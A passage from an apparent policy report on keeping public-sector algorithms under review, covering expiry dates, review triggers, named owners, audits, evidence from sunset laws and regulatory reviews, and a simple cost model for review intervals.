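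The Canadian record partly supports this objection. After five years, journalists and researchers were still counting published assessments by hand, and the secretariat was still looking for a way to verify compliance. Departments have little reason to improve under a scheme that does not show which of them are diligent and which are negligent, though the low number of published assessments does not prove that any broke the rules. Canada has bodies that could do more. In 2026, for example, Ontario's auditor general published a special report, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*, on the province's own systems, which the federal directive does not cover.

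Outside checking works best on questions of fact. An auditor can establish whether a department updated its assessment, whether anyone tested for bias, and whether the official who signed the form had read it. The auditor can also compare the reasons a department gave at launch with what has happened since. For example, if a department automated its grants to cope with a recession, an auditor can tell without special expertise that the recession is over. But in a democracy, ministers and the officials who answer to them should decide what the grants should now achieve, and an auditor who made that decision would be taking over the programme.

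## Proposals for expiry dates, review triggers and named owners

An automated system normally keeps running until someone decides to stop it. Several recent proposals would make a system stop unless someone decided to keep it. Others would require an organisation to reconsider a system after certain events, or would let a named official, an independent critic or the people affected start a review.

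### Stopping a system unless someone renews it

A sunset clause ends a law or programme on a set date unless someone renews it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) suggests that public bodies could adopt one when they introduce AI that makes decisions about people. The body would evaluate the system after, for example, three years, and would consider abolishing it if the results were disappointing. This is milder than an ordinary sunset clause, because the system would continue unless officials chose to abolish it.

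*AI and the Public Sector* (2026), by the campaign group Open Rights Group, proposes a stricter rule for the UK. Parliament and regulators could set an end date for any public-sector system that poses a high risk to human rights, after which the system would need fresh approval to continue. The renewal would take account of changes in technology, the law, the system's effects on society and public expectations.

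Under such a rule, the city that selects people for a training course might have to reapply after three years, even if 80 of its 100 trainees still completed the course. A regulator who considered public expectations could object that residents wanted jobs rather than certificates. But Open Rights Group also writes about keeping systems "effective in the tasks to which they are assigned", and a regulator who applied only that test could renew the tool based on its completion rate.

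Renewal can also become a formality. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, allows an organisation to operate a system only with a current authorisation record and requires a new record to continue. Any exception to the rules needs a reason, an approver and an expiry date, which would make it harder for a temporary exception to become permanent unnoticed. But *R-BED* warns that its rules "check a record, not the world". A record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system, and it could also describe one with a pointless objective.

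An expiry date has little force if the organisation cannot manage without the system. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) describes how Arkansas officials scrambled to find another way to allocate home care after a court ruled against the algorithm that set disabled people's hours. *The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes that a city and its supplier agree in their contract on when to recommission the system, what updates and audits would cost, when the city could pause the system, and how to shut it down. A city that had settled these points before buying would find it easier to refuse a renewal.

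### Events that reopen the choice

Conditions can change long before an expiry date, so *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes that a regulator be able to suspend permission to use a system at any time. The grounds for suspension are a serious incident, inaccurate or incomplete evidence, a change to the system beyond its approved scope, or a change in the regulator's thresholds. These grounds would catch many faults, but not an objective that had become outdated while the system stayed the same.

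*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) proposes that every document governing an AI system should state the conditions under which it remains valid and what would trigger a new evaluation. It describes the current default as "implicit permanent validity". The proposal borrows from DO-330, an aviation standard for software tools, which defines the changes that oblige a company to have a tool qualified again. If the company thinks a change makes no difference, it has to prove this to the certifier.

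The paper gives the example of re-evaluating a system when the collection of documents it searches has changed by more than a set amount. But a condition could also refer to events outside the system. Ofqual, for instance, could have made its aim of steady grades conditional on examiners having pupils' scripts to mark. Cancelling the exams in March 2020 would then have broken that condition, and anyone who wanted to keep the aim would have had to justify it again. The obvious weakness is that someone has to think of the condition in advance.

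A fuller record of the original choice would help with changes nobody foresaw. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that institutions define what they infer from a system's output, about which people, in what setting, over what period, and how that inference will affect the decision. A later reviewer could compare each of these with the current situation.

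Triggers can also depend on a measurement. The city could telephone 20 of its 80 graduates each year and review the tool if fewer than 14 were in steady work. If 90% of graduates had steady work, the chance of a false alarm would be under 1%. If the share had fallen to 50%, the survey would trigger a review more than nine times in ten. A trigger based on course completion would never go off in this example.

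### Making developers justify the system

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that developers should bear the burden of proof from the start. They studied systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. They searched 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 such systems, chose eight with especially serious consequences, and checked each of these against seven objections.

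| Objection | Example |
|---|---|
| An accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision | Higher bail for people likely to reoffend can make reoffending more likely |
| The target differs from what people care about | Placement in foster care, or repeated referrals, stands in for child maltreatment |
| The training data differ from the place of use | In some areas, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the Public Safety Assessment's training data |
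| People's futures are hard to predict | A widely used tool for predicting sepsis did much worse than its maker had claimed |
| Technical fixes do not cure unequal results between groups | Oregon dropped a child welfare tool after critics reported racial bias in a similar one |
| Proper appeals use up the promised savings | A Dutch algorithm accused parents of fraud, often on incorrect data, and they had no recourse |
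| People adapt to the score | A proposed kidney score could have rewarded patients whose kidneys failed sooner |

Wang and colleagues found at least some evidence for all 56 combinations of system and objection. They conclude that such systems should count as illegitimate until a developer shows otherwise. They provide 27 questions, two to five for each objection, and say that developers who cannot answer them satisfactorily should not go ahead. Campaigners can ask the same questions about a system already in use.

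The evidence behind "all 56" is uneven. Much of it is partial, and some comes from related systems or the researchers' own reasoning. The researchers chose the eight systems for their consequences, so the result does not show that every system of this kind fails. It does support asking developers for evidence, since they hold most of the relevant data. Wang and colleagues accept that less is at stake when a travel agency predicts who might want a holiday, and that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse.

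The 27 questions would expose many proxy gaps, but they are less suited to purpose gaps, because Wang and colleagues deliberately judge systems against their stated goals. The questions are also answered before launch. In the researchers' invented example, a state grants driving licences to teenagers whom a model rates as safe. Accidents fall at first, but the licensed teenagers come to see themselves as safe drivers and take more risks, which cancels the improvement. The state would have no reason to notice this if it answered the questions only once, but it might if it had to answer them again each time the model came up for renewal.

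One proposed alternative, giving priority to broad groups instead of ranking individuals, would make objectives easier to revisit. US authorities did this when Covid-19 vaccines were scarce. They put groups such as older people and health workers first instead of ranking everyone by predicted risk of death. People could see which groups came first and argue about the order, and officials could settle the rules for later groups while the first were being vaccinated.

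In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues propose that a company's own employees audit a system before launch. The audit has five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. Scoping is the closest to a review of the objective, because the auditors examine why the company wants the system and what effect it should have. They bring in independent experts and people from marginalised groups, who may question assumptions the developers share. The audit can end with a decision to abandon the system.

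Suppose a consultancy's client wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse. Before testing the tool's accuracy, the auditors would consider what happens to a family after a false alarm and to a child after a missed case. They would also identify who is responsible for each part of the project and collect earlier design documents so that a later reviewer could trace the decisions.

The auditors would be judging their employer's project against the employer's own principles. Raji and colleagues prefer employees for this work because outsiders rarely see training data or unfinished models, but they expect outside audits to continue too. They also warn that checklists can become box-ticking, and advise against yes-or-no questions. Answering "What has changed since we chose the objective?" takes more thought than ticking yes to "Is the objective still appropriate?"

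### Owners, challengers and the people affected

A review needs someone who will act on it. *The urban right to AI* proposes linking each of a system's governance documents to a decision point, a responsible officer, a review trigger and a remedy. Reviews of UK regulations suggest why a name matters. The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which scrutinises government departments' reviews of their regulations, reports in *From review to reform* (2026) that many made a well-supported case for changing a regulation, but nothing happened afterwards. The RPC wants every such recommendation to have an owner, an action plan, a timetable, a named official or team, and a way to track progress.

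The drawback of naming owners is that they then judge their own choices. *Are regulations achieving their objectives?* (Gibson and Kenche, 2023) lists concern about exposing past failures among the reasons governments skip reviews. US bank regulators tried to counter this with "effective challenge" from people who had no stake in a model. Open Rights Group wants an independent public authority, accountable to Parliament, that could block systems, enforce audits and control what each system may be used for.

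Such an authority could decide whether the owner had given a good enough reason for keeping an objective, and refuse renewal if not, leaving the minister or official in charge to decide what to pursue instead. An owner could then no longer keep an objective without justifying it.

People affected by a system often have the best reason to question it but the least power to do so. Computer Weekly reports that a bill from the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones would require the UK government to provide an independent dispute service for people challenging automated decisions, and public authorities to publish impact assessments. The Conservative peer Viscount Camrose called it "unrealistic" to require assessments even before purchase, and thought the bill too prescriptive because public bodies' needs vary so much. The government considered legislation unnecessary, according to Computer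 Weekly.

A dispute service of this kind would reopen a decision but not necessarily the design behind it. A pupil who won an appeal in 2020 might have got a better grade while the formula stayed the same for everyone else. The service could do more if it grouped complaints with a common cause and the owner of the objective had to answer them publicly. Open Rights Group is wary of relying on complaints because individuals must then discover and prove the harm themselves. It proposes that affected people take part in the new authority's work, much as patients now sit on the UK's transplant advisory groups.

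### What expiry dates have done to laws

Legislatures used expiry dates long before anyone proposed them for algorithms. Temporary laws in Israel rose from 3.49% of all legislation in the first parliament to 15.41% in the nineteenth. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) found that most of them had expired, although critics often assume that legislatures renew such laws routinely. Expiry dates can therefore work, but some of these laws probably dealt with passing problems and would have lost their importance anyway.

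Emergency laws are a harder test of expiry dates because governments may want to keep the powers. Westminster Foundation for Democracy (2022) found that sunset clauses often fail to stop such laws from continuing, and that a clause's effect depends on how well legislators review the law before renewing it.

Since the 1970s, US states have used sunset laws, which close a whole agency on a set date unless the legislature votes to keep it. Jones and Quandt studied the results using state data from 1963 to 2022. According to Cicero Institute's *New Research*, they compared changes in states that adopted the laws with changes in states that did not (difference-in-differences). They also combined other states into an artificial comparison for each adopter (synthetic control).

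In the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Quandt reports an average estimate that adopting a sunset law is associated with a rise of about 27% in economic output per person within ten years. It seems unlikely that reviewing agencies caused such a large rise, and differences between the states probably explain much of it. The effect shrank when the researchers excluded poorly matched states, and it was negative for some groups of states.

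The gains tapered off after about five years, which Quandt attributes to early reviews clearing out the least useful agencies. After that, agencies learned how to survive a review and the process became routine. He recommends renewing an agency only if legislators vote to do so.

Texas offers some evidence that reviews need not become routine. Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) credits the state's sunset commission with 100 proposed changes to the law in a recent round and estimated net savings of $135 million over five years. Estimated savings since 1985 reached $1.1 billion, or $17 per dollar spent on the commission, up from $16 before that round. These estimates do not show whether the agencies were pursuing better aims.

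If nothing stops when a review date passes, people can miss it, as UK government departments often do. Many UK regulations must by law be reviewed within five years, but Gibson and Kenche report that departments completed fewer than 40% of these reviews on time. In April 2025, 85 reviews were overdue, more than 40% of them at the Department for Transport, according to RPC (2025), which published a league table of the departments with the worst records. RPC's *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (2026) reports that the backlog fell to 47 by December but was still 47 the following May, as new reviews had become overdue while departments finished old ones. The energy department promised to clear its backlog by autumn 2025 and then by April 2026, but missed both dates.

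Australian departments complete close to 100% of required reviews, even though the requirement is set by government policy and not by legislation, as it is in Britain. Australia requires reviews mainly for regulations with a large effect on the economy. A central office publishes a list of reviews that are due and uses pressure from the prime minister to chase late ones. Expiry dates are therefore not the only way to get reviews done, although few algorithms will get this kind of attention from a prime minister.

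### Why organisations abandon algorithms

Johnson and colleagues looked for campaigns to end the use of particular algorithms, using incident databases, earlier research, web searches and conversations with experts. They selected 40 systems, including hiring tools, chatbots and police software, and built a timeline for each from public documents. Organisations had abandoned 24 of them in at least one place, and the other 16 were still in use.

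Most of the 24 systems ended because the organisation that built or used them chose to drop them, often after public pressure. Oregon's human services department had been piloting a tool to predict child maltreatment for four years, and decided to halt it two weeks after the Associated Press published a critical story. Pittsburgh tried out predictive policing for more than a year before the public knew. Court cases took years. In Idaho, the lawyers for people who lost home care worked 2,000 hours and spent over $40,000 on experts.

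The researchers chose cases that covered many fields and had left enough public records, so 24 out of 40 is not a success rate for campaigns. The study also can't show how often organisations quietly end a system after their own review. In the project *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues looked more broadly at systems that governments had paused or cancelled. They had found more than 50 when they published early results in The MJ. The reasons for stopping the systems overlapped, and in some cases staff had found a system less useful than they expected.

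One of the 40 cases did lead to a new target variable. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a model that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic claimed an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, but an outside study in 2021 measured 0.63. Epic then rebuilt the model with different inputs and a different target, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. A bad performance figure prompted the company to reconsider what the model predicted, but an objective can become outdated without producing one.

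Johnson and colleagues found that organisations dropped stand-alone products, such as chatbots, more easily than systems that other work depended on. They also found that when a city cancelled a contract, the vendor often kept selling the product elsewhere. In most cases where a system had been in use, nobody reopened its past decisions. An expiry date could limit future harm, but it would not reverse past decisions such as the rejection of a job applicant.

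### How often to review

A simple model shows what determines a sensible interval between reviews. It is an illustration with invented figures. Suppose a review costs c, an objective goes stale at a yearly rate r, and a stale objective costs h a year until a review corrects it. If reviews take place every T years, the chance that the objective goes stale between two of them is about rT when r is small. On average this happens halfway through, so the objective stays stale for T/2 years. The expected cost of staleness per interval is rT × T/2 × h. Dividing by T and adding the yearly cost of reviews gives

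yearly cost ≈ c/T + rhT/2.

This is lowest when the two parts are equal, which gives

T = √(2c/(rh)).

With c = £100,000, r = 0.1 and h = £2 million, the best interval is one year.

| Time between reviews | Reviews, per year | Staleness, per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | £200,000 | £50,000 | £250,000 |
| 1 year | £100,000 | £100,000 | £200,000 |
| 2 years | £50,000 | £200,000 | £250,000 |
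| 5 years | £20,000 | £500,000 | £520,000 |

The formula overstates the cost at five years because it puts the chance of going stale in that time at 50%, when it is about 39%. The exact figure is about £446,000, still more than double the cost of yearly reviews. But if staleness cost only £80,000 a year, the formula would give a review interval of five years. A single interval for every system will therefore be too long for some and wastefully short for others.

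The quality of a review matters as much as its timing. Suppose each review corrects a stale objective only half the time, because the reviewers miss the problem or nobody acts on their report. Correcting it then takes two reviews on average, and the average stale period rises from T/2 to 3T/2. With yearly reviews, staleness costs £300,000 a year instead of £100,000. Reviewing about every seven months would reduce that, but the total cost of reviews and staleness would still be about £346,000 a year. The organisation could achieve the same total with reviews that cost three times as much and always led to a correction. Extra money is better spent on giving reviewers time, evidence and authority than on holding more meetings.

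Good triggers allow longer intervals between scheduled reviews. If triggers caught half of all changes immediately, the rate of changes left for scheduled reviews to catch would fall from 0.1 to 0.05, and the best interval would rise to about 17 months.

The model leaves out the time it takes for evidence to build up. When the UK government proposed reviewing regulations after two years instead of five, Gibson and Kenche warned that a premature review can be worse than none, because it uses up resources and may prevent a better one later. The city cannot learn after six months whether its graduates have found steady work. The model also assumes that the objective was right at the start, so it does not apply to an objective that nobody has examined, which people should question before launch.

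Another objection is that frequent change makes results hard to compare and leaves people unsure which rules apply to them. Pupils from different years compete for the same jobs, so their results need to be comparable, and a single change took years after the 2018 law on mortgage credit scores. But frequent reviews need not lead to frequent changes. In the example, conditions change about once in ten years, so most yearly reviews would leave the objective unchanged.

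When a review finds a stale objective, the owner can weigh the cost of changing it against the harm of keeping it. Suppose new software, retraining and lost comparability would cost £500,000. If the old objective does £2 million of harm a year, the change pays for itself in three months. If the harm is £50,000 a year, the change takes ten years to pay for itself, and the owner might reasonably keep the old objective, record why, and set a date to review it again.
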